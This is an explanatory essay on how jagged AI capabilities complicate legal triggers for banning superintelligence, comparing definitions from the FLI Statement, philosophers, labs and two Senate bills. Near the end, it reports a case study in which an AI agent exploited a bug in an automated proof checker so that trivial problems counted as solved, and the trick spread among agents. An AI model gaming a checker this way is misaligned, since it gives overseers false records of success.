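# Uneven AI capabilities and bans on superintelligence defined by "essentially all cognitive tasks"

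## Uneven AI systems and the call to ban superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence far more capable than people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many definitions that usually refers to AI about as capable as a person across most such tasks. People disagree about how wide the range must be before a system counts as superintelligent. This vagueness does little harm in ordinary discussion, but campaigners now want governments to ban superintelligence, and a ban needs a threshold that developers can recognise before they cross it. That threshold is hard to define because existing AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

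### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a prohibition is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on October 22, 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology. In a single sentence, the signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until it also has "strong public buy-in".

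More than 800 people had signed the petition when it was released, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and the Future of Life Institute counted over 15,000 by that evening. The total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 signatures that the campaign group Ekō gathered. The early signatories came from across American politics and beyond. The institute's launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; the web copy is dated March 2026), lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. It also reports a US poll in which 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until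 scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

The demand does not define superintelligence. The phrase people most often quote as its definition comes from a separate context note above it, where the institute says many AI companies hope to build, within a decade, systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The phrase was written to describe a corporate goal, not to set a legal threshold. The launch announcement uses a looser version, which requires superintelligence to outperform all humans only at "most cognitive tasks", and bills use other wordings. The difference between "most" and "essentially all" would hardly matter for a system that was equally good at everything, but it can determine whether the ban applies to an uneven one.

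Several people pointed out the missing detail as soon as the Statement appeared, and Zvi Mowshowitz collected the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, a policy writer, objected that any workable version of the ban would be much less pleasant to sign than the Statement, and did not see how existing research could continue under a rule of "not until it is safe". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, agreed that the text was not a detailed policy proposal and that much work remained.

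Tegmark's comparison with child labour seems right about how political demands begin, but it offers less reassurance about turning them into law. Legislators who banned child labour could set an age limit, and nearly everyone's age is easy to establish. Superintelligence has no such single number. Ball similarly answered that child labour rules are far easier to put into practice.

Mowshowitz, who also signed, read the demand as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence. On this reading, the ban depends on what a developer is likely to produce rather than on what a finished system can do. Some forecasting looks unavoidable, since the signatories want to stop development and a test that only a completed superintelligence can fail would come too late. But a regulator still has to know what counts as superintelligence to forecast whether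 a project will lead to it.

### Where the word "jagged" comes from

Researchers call the unevenness of AI systems "jaggedness". The term goes back to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, September 2023), which described two randomised experiments with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm. Some consultants worked without AI, some with GPT-4, the most capable model at the time, and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing instructions for it.

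About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks related to inventing and marketing a new product. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their output more highly. The other half worked on a business case that the researchers had chosen because it lay beyond GPT-4's abilities. Solving it required reconciling figures in a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes, and GPT-4 handled the figures but missed the clues. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives the results from the version published in Organization Science in March 2026. Consultants without AI reached the right answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who had also received the introduction.

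Dell'Acqua and colleagues described AI's abilities as a jagged frontier, where two tasks that seem about equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides. That image is still in use, but the experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They used GPT-4, which is long out of date, and they compared people with and without AI help, so there is no score for the AI alone.

Part of its appeal is that it describes a real difference between AI systems and people. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that a person's skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, but that this inference fails for AI. Schools and employers depend on the inference whenever they set an exam, because they test a small sample of what a person may later have to do and assume the person can do the rest. A regulator could not rely on a similarly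 small sample to show that an AI system outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks.

### A strength and a weakness from late 2026

The most capable AI systems have advanced a long way since 2023. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the result after checking that the formal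 statement matched the informal one, that the code compiled, that it proved the theorem and that it did not exploit a bug in Lean.

Alpöge guided Claude over months of repeated attempts, so this result should not be credited to Claude alone. Torres notes that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasted it with the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. Any legal comparison with people would need to settle, among other things, how much human help a system may have while it takes a test.

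AI models do much worse than people at some visual judgments that people make at a glance. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests these with questions about images that call for quick, intuitive judgment, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. Human participants passed 93.1% of the time. The strongest model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 53.6% of the time, even at its highest setting for reasoning effort.

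Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, partially explained why AI systems do well at mathematics and badly at some other tasks in an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. Toner pointed out that developers improve their models by rewarding correct answers, which works best where a computer can tell which answers are correct, as it can in mathematics and programming but not in planning an event or choosing a business strategy. Toner added that some work depends on background knowledge that nobody can easily paste into a model as text, such as which official to telephone when a university's finance system will not accept a form, and that some work involves opponents who are trying to make the system fail.

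The remaining weaknesses can also be hard to identify. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who co-wrote the 2023 study, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged it "almost" an AGI, meaning AI as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. Its gaps were no longer simple errors. Mollick had asked the model to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, in a form that people would enjoy. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was childish. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it but had not identified either one unprompted. Mollick was unsure whether this reflected a weakness in the AI, a difference in taste or a badly specified request. A court or regulator would face the same doubt, and its decision would have much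 greater consequences.

### Capability profiles and legal triggers

A *capability profile* is a system's scores on a set of tasks, each compared with human performance. On the image test, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6 and the human participants scored 93.1, so its entry in the profile is about 0.58. *Jaggedness* is unevenness in the profile, and the *floor* is the level the system reaches on its weakest tasks. A *trigger* is the condition that brings a system under a legal ban. A *breadth test* is a trigger that depends on how many tasks or domains a system does better than people. The strictest breadth test, the *all-tasks test*, requires a system to outperform people at every cognitive task.

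Researchers have measured the capability profiles of real systems with batteries of tests, but a hypothetical system is simpler to reason about. The one below has invented scores in ten families of tasks, and in each family 1.0 is the level of the best human.

| Task family (invented example) | Score (best human = 1.0) |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.6 |
| Security research | 1.5 |
| Software | 1.4 |
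| Biology | 1.3 |
| Persuasion | 1.2 |
| AI research | 1.2 |
| Forecasting | 1.1 |
| Visual puzzles | 0.9 |
| Running an event | 0.7 |
| Learning on the job | 0.6 |

The mean score is 1.15, the lowest is 0.6, and seven of the ten scores exceed 1.0. Whether the system is a superintelligence depends on which of these measures the law uses. If "most cognitive tasks" means more than half of the families, the system qualifies. If "essentially all" means nine families in ten, it falls two families short, and if the law requires all tasks, it falls three short. The word "significantly" in the context note could matter just as much. If it requires a margin of 25% over the best human, only mathematics, security research, software and biology count, and the system no longer qualifies even under "most".

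A trigger could use the mean instead, but the mean can rise without any improvement in the system's weak areas. For example, raising the mathematics score from 1.6 to 3.0 would lift the mean to 1.29. If the trigger used the floor, the system could double its scores in the other nine families and still stay outside the ban as long as it was worse than the best human at learning on the job.

The result also depends on which humans the system is compared with. The table uses the best human in each task family, who may be a different person each time, and no living person would score close to 1.0 in all ten. A score of 0.7 at running an event might still beat most people who have tried it. In the launch announcement, Bengio warned of systems that could surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks" within a few years. By that lower standard, the invented system might have no weak families.

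How much an AI system's weakest abilities matter depends on the use, and they matter a great deal for replacing a whole job. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick wrote that a system is only as functional as its worst components. He cited a project in which researchers used GPT-4.1 to redo an entire issue of Cochrane reviews, which are rigorous surveys of medical evidence. They finished in two days work that would normally take about 12 person-years, but the model could not open supplementary files or write to scientists for unpublished data. These gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors but meant that a human expert was still needed.

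An AI system may be able to cause harm without being able to do essentially all cognitive tasks. Someone who wants to break into computer networks, for example, doesn't need a system that can run an event. A *dangerous capability cluster* is a limited set of abilities that together suffice for catastrophic harm or for loss of human control. In the invented profile, the abilities most likely to form such a cluster (security research, biology, persuasion and AI research) all score above 1.0. Toner said that lasting jaggedness is compatible with AI that is very disruptive in the short run.

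People who study AI disagree about whether its weak points will all reach human level. Mollick describes the view of the writer Tomas Pueyo, who expects even AI's relative weak points to end up above human level because AI is improving so fast while the range of human ability stays mostly fixed. Mollick thinks it possible that AI never fully covers what people can do, for instance because models do not permanently remember and learn from new tasks. Toner reports another common expectation, that AI will fix its own weaknesses once it can do AI research, and does not dismiss it. If Pueyo is right, a system will eventually pass even a strict breadth test, though perhaps long after it has become powerful, but no system will ever pass if the possibility Mollick raises comes true.

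Anyone who wants to turn the Statement into law must therefore answer three questions. Can any AI system meet a trigger that requires outperforming people at essentially all cognitive tasks? If people are still as good or better at a few tasks, how should those exceptions count under the ban? And could a system become dangerous while scores like 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 still keep it outside the ban?

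## How definitions and bills word the required breadth

The strictest definitions of superintelligence come from philosophers and AI companies. Two bills in the US Senate also define the term, and both require less than superiority at nearly everything. Four choices of wording account for most of the difference. The quantifier ("all", "virtually all", "most" or "a broad range") sets how much a system must cover. The verb determines whether the system must match people or exceed them. The unit may be a task, a domain or a kind of paid work. Breadth may be the only condition, or the drafter may join it to others with "and" or "or".

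### Definitions from philosophy and the AI companies

The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom offered it tentatively and used it to exclude programs such as chess engines, which are superhuman in only one domain. "Virtually" allows a few exceptions, and "of interest" lets a reader disregard domains that nobody cares about, though it doesn't specify whose interest counts. This looseness suits a book about long-run possibilities, but a prosecutor enforcing a ban would have to argue over the meaning of each of these words.

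Bostrom's formula combines how well a system performs with how wide a range of tasks it covers. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates the two separately. Its performance scale starts at "emerging" and rises through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to a top level, where the system outperforms every human. A general system at that level counts as artificial superintelligence. To be general, a system needs to cover only a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, rather than virtually all of them.

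A later Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), raised both requirements. It defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Its example of such a collective is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The report fixes the date because people become more capable as their tools improve, and without a fixed date they could in principle match any superintelligence by building one and handing it the task.

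The report also considers a definition under which a system is superintelligent if it performs about as well alone as it does with a large group of humans helping. A weakness would then matter only to the extent that human help raised the combined score. Genewein and colleagues preferred the comparison with expert collectives, partly because this definition could set the bar much higher still.

Behind both versions is a theoretical measure of general intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the report's co-authors, proposed in 2007:

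score(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the system, μ is a task, and the sum runs over every task a computer could in principle simulate. V is the reward the system can expect to earn on the task. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, and each extra bit halves the task's weight. As with the mean in the previous section, strength at some tasks makes up for weakness at others. Genewein and colleagues use the formula only to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, and they note that a real system may still be better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The formula could not serve as a legal test because no program can calculate K for every task.

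OpenAI's 2018 Charter uses a different unit, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Although this definition is not for superintelligence, it shows that weighing work by its value can change whether a system qualifies. The invented system in the previous section beats the best human in seven of ten task families. Suppose the other three (visual puzzles, running an event and learning on the job) make up 55% of the value of all paid work. The system then leads in only 45% of paid work by value, which is too little to count as "most".

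Those weights would also shift as AI spread. Genewein and colleagues expect any cognitive tasks that still require people to become economic bottlenecks. If pay for those tasks rose while the price of automated work collapsed, a system could drop back below OpenAI's threshold without getting worse at anything.

### The two Senate bills

The first bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is also known as S. 2938. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on September 29, 2025. To count as artificial superintelligence under the bill, an AI must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

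- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across "most domains or tasks", including those related to decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.
- It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

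In the second condition, the word "including" could matter more than "most". It may only introduce examples of domains that count towards the total, but a court might conclude that a system has to match people at learning in particular. The invented system scores only 0.6 at learning on the job, so on that reading it would fall outside the definition no matter how many other families it led.

The uncertainty would matter little in S. 2938, because the bill doesn't ban superintelligence. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The definition of superintelligence only guides what the programme studies. Officials would assess whether systems might reach that level and draw up options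 for Congress, up to and including nationalisation.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent superintelligence, welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but accepted that it would not by itself stop anyone from building superintelligence. The bill has made little progress. In mid-2026, the *S. 2938* page on Legisletter, a site that tracks legislation, still listed the bill's September 2025 referral to the Senate Commerce Committee as the latest action.

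The second bill would impose an actual ban. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced it on September 3, 2026. The summary they released that day, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as a superintelligence if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity.

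Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on September 23. Sanders's office has posted the full text, and the federal government's publishing service carries the official version as S. 5493. The quantifier seems to have changed to "most" before the bill was introduced. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the introduced text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. Journalists' paraphrases often don't preserve the exact verb, so neither account shows that the sponsors dropped "match". The change to "most" is more plausible because "most domains or tasks" appears verbatim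 in S. 2938.

Sanders and Casar probably borrowed from the earlier bill, S. 2938, since their summary repeats several of its phrases almost word for word. Under S. 2938, a system must meet three conditions to count as a superintelligence, including the ability to modify its own functions. But the newer bill lists that ability as one of several "superintelligence precursor characteristics", any one of which is enough to make a system illegal.

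*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the bill lists six precursors, meaning characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the capacity to deceive humans. These three precursors do not require a system to be capable across a broad range of tasks.

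The bill would also pause work on advanced AI. Stan reports that this covers systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and both it and S. 2938 will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, limited to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems.

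### The invented system under each formula

The table applies each definition's wording to the same hypothetical system. It compares the system with the best individual human unless the definition specifies another comparison. Here, "virtually all" and "essentially all" both mean nine in ten task families.

| Source | Breadth required | Other conditions | Is the invented system covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
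| All-tasks test | Exceed people at every task | None | No: 7 of 10 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, context note | Significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | None | No: 7 of 10, or 4 with a 25% margin |
| Bostrom | Greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest | None | No: 7 of 10, or 4 with a 25% margin |
| Genewein and colleagues | Exceed large expert collectives on virtually all tasks | None | No: 1 of 10 if a collective scores 1.5 in every family |
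| Morris and colleagues, top level | Outperform every human on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Range includes learning new skills | Probably not: 7 of 10, but only 0.6 at learning |
| OpenAI Charter (AGI) | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | High autonomy | Depends on the value of each family |
| U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 | Match or exceed people across most domains or tasks | And autonomy, and potential self-modification | Only if it meets the other two conditions |
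| Sanders and Casar, September 3 summary | Match or exceed people across a broad range of domains or tasks | Or able to disempower humanity | Yes |
| Introduced Sanders–Casar bill, as Stan reports it | Beat people in most domains or tasks | Or able to destroy or disempower humanity | Yes: 7 of 10 |

Suppose a later version raises its score on visual puzzles to 1.1 and on running an event to 1.05. It now leads in nine of the ten task families, which is enough for "essentially all" if the law sets no minimum margin. It still fails the all-tasks test because it scores 0.6 at learning on the job.

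"Most" and "a broad range" both cover the system, but its weaknesses matter more under "most", which is a fraction. If a regulator added ten more families to the list and the system trailed people in all of them, it would lead in seven of 20 and no longer qualify under that wording. "A broad range" is closer to a simple count, so adding those families would make little difference. A developer charged under "most" could therefore defend itself by listing things its system does badly, but such a list would barely help under "a broad range".

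The choice between "match or exceed" and "exceed" doesn't change the result for this system, because none of its scores is exactly 1.0. It would change the result for a system that scored exactly 1.0 in all ten families. That system would have the required ability in every family under "match or exceed", and so meet even the strictest quantifier, but would have it in no family under "exceed".

The choice between "and" and "or" matters most for a narrow but dangerous system. A system might beat people in only four of the ten task families: security research, biology, persuasion and AI research. It would fail the breadth condition in S. 2938 and so fall outside that definition, whatever else it could do. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, it would count as a superintelligence if those four abilities were enough to disempower humanity.

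### Whether "a broad range" already covers public models

The best public models may already meet the definition in the September 3 summary. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. If Brockman meant AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it, Astra would outperform people at most economically valuable work, which seems to require matching them across a broad range of tasks.

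Genewein and colleagues offer better evidence than an executive's remark on launch day, which is weak evidence. They judge that current models are superhuman in many respects though not yet general enough to be AGI. Their examples include an AI system that found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted fixes for them. In another example, AI translated a 500,000-line program into a different programming language in under two weeks. They also cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch and AI-generated proposals for using existing drugs against other diseases. These results cover several domains, but whether that counts as "a broad range" depends on how a court reads the phrase.

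Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the kind of definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used five families of definition to assess the claim that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under three others, which rely on a ladder of capability levels, a psychological model of human abilities, or how efficiently a system learns. Under the fifth, based on economic substitution, the claim could not be judged without evidence about jobs.

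Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the individual verdicts may be out of date because the sources are from 2024 and 2025. The disagreement between definitions is harder to dismiss. It matters here because the Sanders–Casar summary refers to "performance and capabilities", which puts it closest to the one family of definitions under which the claim succeeded.

Aguilera Briones also points out that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The choice of humans may decide whether the Sanders–Casar wording already covers public models. If "human" means an ordinary educated adult, the best models of late 2026 very probably match human performance across a broad range of tasks. If it means the best human at each task, the case for coverage is much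 weaker, and a developer could fairly say that its system leads in only a handful of fields. The summary doesn't settle which meaning applies. To apply "most domains or tasks", both sides would also need to agree on a list of domains or tasks to count.

The precursor list may make the argument about breadth unnecessary. Reason observes that the sponsors' press release introducing the bill described today's models as able to hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. Developers could dispute whether their systems "greatly" accelerate research, but the bill also covers systems that automate it, and the sponsors appear to have conceded that today's models do. The prohibition extends to possessing and funding such a system, and the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

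Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. He is right about the pause, which has a computing threshold, but he did not answer Reason's complaint about the permanent ban.

### The objection that the ban covers human-level AI

A critic can object that the September 3 wording describes AGI but calls it superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and such a system would clearly match human performance across a broad range. The sponsors would then be permanently banning the technology that OpenAI set as its goal in its Charter, under a name that usually refers to something far more powerful.

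The sponsors' public statements strengthen this objection because they describe a narrower target. Axios quotes Sanders calling superintelligence a mind "smarter than any human", able to operate beyond human control. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence" or could overthrow governments. In a clip transcribed in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar defines superintelligence as AI that people can no longer control or turn off, and he doesn't mention how many things it can do. A system that only matched people at many tasks and shut down when told to would fit none of these descriptions.

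The bill's second definition already covers every system that can disempower humanity, whatever its breadth, so the first adds only systems that match people at many things but cannot disempower humanity. A critic could say that those are the systems worth having. Some people who share the sponsors' concern also think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

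Supporters could reply that nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity, and that failing to find that ability would prove little. Breadth is much easier to observe. On this view, the first definition sets an early limit because a developer that waits for proof that a system meets the second may have waited too long. The word "match" serves the same purpose, since a ban that began only above human level would leave no room for error in a developer's forecasts. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the bill, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

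They could also argue that a human-level system's effects would not stay at human level. Genewein and colleagues note that owners of digital minds can copy them exactly, run them faster and let them share what they learn. A company with one system as good as a human expert could soon have a million of them. The report suggests that a system no better than expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

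This second reply is better, but it does not justify the whole September 3 definition. Copying multiplies whatever a system can do, but a system could match people at translation, summarising, exam questions and customer service without having any ability that becomes dangerous when multiplied. If each copy needs a person to set its next task, the number of people available also limits what the copies can do. Supporters who rely on this argument therefore have good reason to restore the first condition of S. 2938, which requires a superintelligence to be able to work autonomously for long periods.

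## Whether a test covering every task could be met

Neither Senate bill requires a system to beat people at every task, but some well-known descriptions of superintelligence do. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an encyclopedia entry edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, traces the concept to the mathematician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". MIRI has described superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities". Taken literally, these descriptions fit no possible system, since no system can far surpass a person who already does something perfectly. They were presumably not meant literally, but a court might read a statute that way. A softer phrase such as "essentially all" has to allow for the many exceptions to the strict version.

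### One failure is enough

A claim about every task is false if it fails for a single one. In a court case, the developer would therefore only have to find one task at which some person does as well as the system, while the prosecutor would have to show that no such task exists. Testing a sample would not be enough, because if a system falls short at one task in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing every failure.

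Even a very strong system would probably fail at least one task if its results on different tasks were independent. A system with a 99% chance of beating the best human at each of 1,000 tasks would lose ten on average, and its chance of winning all of them would be about 0.004% (0.99^1,000). It would need a 99.93% chance at each task to have an even chance of winning them all.

But the results are correlated, because one model performs all the tasks and a better model usually improves at many of them at once. The simplest way to see the effect is to sort the 1,000 tasks into equal groups and assume the system wins or loses each group as a whole.

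| How the results move | Chance of winning all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| Every task independent | 0.004% |
| 100 groups | 37% |
| 10 groups | 90% |
| All tasks together | 99% |

The answer therefore depends almost entirely on how strongly abilities are correlated across tasks, which the 99% figure doesn't show. The calculation is a poor reason to think that no system could ever pass. However, even with strong correlation, the chance of winning every task can't exceed the chance of winning the hardest one, so a system that has no chance of winning one of the tasks has no chance of passing.

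Independence is a better assumption for measurement errors. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a ladder of AI levels with superintelligence at the top. Among other conditions, a superintelligence must beat groups of human experts in every family of tasks tested, by a statistically significant margin such as two standard errors. Suppose a system is truly better in every family, by four standard errors. Random variation would make it miss the required margin in any one family about 2% of the time. It would pass a test of ten families 79% of the time and a test of 1,000 families practically never. A regulator could reduce this problem by testing each family more heavily, at greater expense.

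Correlation also affects how capable a system would be by the time it passed. If the invented system from the first section improved by the same proportion everywhere until its weakest score, 0.6 for learning on the job, reached 1.0, it would score 2.0 for AI research and about 2.7 for mathematics. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, calls worst-case performance a "lagging indicator" for this reason. Coey argues that judging a system by its worst task is closer to incautious here, although it usually sounds cautious. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion series, also suggests that the first machine to match people at every skill would be far better than them at many. Both arguments depend on the weak areas not catching up. Developers who concentrated on those areas could produce a more even system, though it would still have to pass its hardest task.

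### Tasks that leave no room to win

A *ceiling task* is one that people already do perfectly or nearly so. The standard example is tic-tac-toe, where a careful player can always force at least a draw. Arbital requires a superintelligence to be either significantly better than all humans or "optimal", meaning that nobody could do better, so it could tie at tic-tac-toe and still qualify. The entry adds that a superintelligence determined to win a real game might sabotage its opponent, so a test would also need rules about what counts as part of the task. Some other tasks leave no room for improvement because intelligence doesn't help. For example, nobody can predict fair coin tosses better than chance.

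Requiring AI to beat people by a set margin creates many more ceiling tasks. If "significantly outperform" means scoring 25% higher than people, no system can do so on a test where people score above 80%, because even a perfect score would fall short. On the image test described earlier, people passed 93.1% of the time, so a flawless system would score only 7% higher. But whether a system could do much better than people depends on whether the law compares scores or error rates. People failed the image test 6.9% of the time, so a system that failed 0.5% of the time would make about one-fourteenth as many mistakes.

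In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering problem, where "steering" means bringing about a chosen outcome. They exclude ceiling tasks by limiting the comparison to problems "where there is room to substantially improve over human performance".

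This wording solves the tic-tac-toe problem, but it can treat uneven systems differently from Arbital's. GPT-6 Astra did far worse than people on the image test. If a court decided that people were already too good at that test to leave substantial room for improvement, the book's definition would exclude it, and the developer could no longer use the model's poor result to argue that the ban didn't apply. Arbital's wording would keep the test, and the model would fail it. A legislator worried that the ban might apply too late should prefer the book's version, while one who wants it to cover only systems without ordinary weaknesses should prefer Arbital's.

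### Tasks whose value depends on the performer

*Human-valued tasks* have value partly because a person does them. Chess engines have been stronger than the best players for decades, yet audiences still follow human championships. An AI system might write a better sermon than a priest, but many churches would not accept it as a minister of the sacraments. It might weigh evidence more accurately than twelve jurors, but the defendant would not get a trial by fellow citizens. Someone who values a friend's company may not want an AI instead, even if it listens better.

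A sermon, a verdict or a chess move can be good or bad no matter who produces it. If the law defines the task as producing the output, an AI system can outperform humans, but if it requires the performer to be human, no AI system can even attempt the task. Such a system would fail for reasons unrelated to cognitive ability, such as being ineligible for ordination. It would be odd to exempt it from a ban on superintelligence on those grounds.

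Blind judging can separate a sermon's quality from the effect of knowing who wrote it. Judges compare an AI's sermon with a human's without knowing which is which, then compare them again with the authors named. If the AI's sermon wins the first comparison but loses the second, the difference comes from naming the authors, and the regulator should use the first result.

Blind ratings work less well for companionship. A person who unknowingly exchanges messages with a machine for a year may rate the conversations highly and still feel cheated on learning the truth. Hiding the companion's identity removes part of what the person wanted, so the ratings can measure conversation but not friendship. A regulator could reasonably decide that only the conversation is a cognitive task, but would be basing that decision on the law's purpose rather than on the test results.

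Blind judging also becomes harder as systems improve. Genewein and colleagues note that human judges may be unable to evaluate superhuman work, or at least to keep up with its volume. Automated judges can be fooled. In a 2026 case study that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but an automated judge without such warnings would have recorded success.

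Some other tasks can be done by only one particular person. Only Maria can cast Maria's vote, consent to her surgery or testify to what she saw from her window. These tasks are a problem for the phrase "outperform all humans" because there are billions of them and every other human fails at them too. Some, like testifying, depend on private information. If Maria wrote down what she saw, a system might describe it more clearly than she could, so a fair comparison would give both the same information. Her vote and consent, however, count legally only if she gives them herself. These tasks test legal standing rather than intelligence, so a statute can safely leave them out.

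### Newly invented tasks and *The Relativity of AGI*

People can always invent another task. Someone who makes up a card game may be the best player in the world the next day. An AI system that learns quickly might overtake the inventor within an hour, but people could keep inventing games and would need to beat the system at only one. A developer could even hire people to look for weaknesses in its own system and design tasks around them.

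Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives this problem a mathematical form. The paper concerns AGI rather than superintelligence, but a test of breadth raises the same issue for both. For Majumdar, a system is general only in relation to a set of tasks, the weight given to each task, a way of scoring them, and a budget of resources such as time and computing power. It must satisfy nine conditions, including transfer of skill between tasks and robustness to small changes. The condition for breadth is:

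P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here P is the probability that the system reaches the pass mark θ on a task drawn at random according to the weights, and δ is the share of tasks, by weight, that it may fail. The all-tasks test is the limiting case where δ is zero and the pass mark is just above the best human's score.

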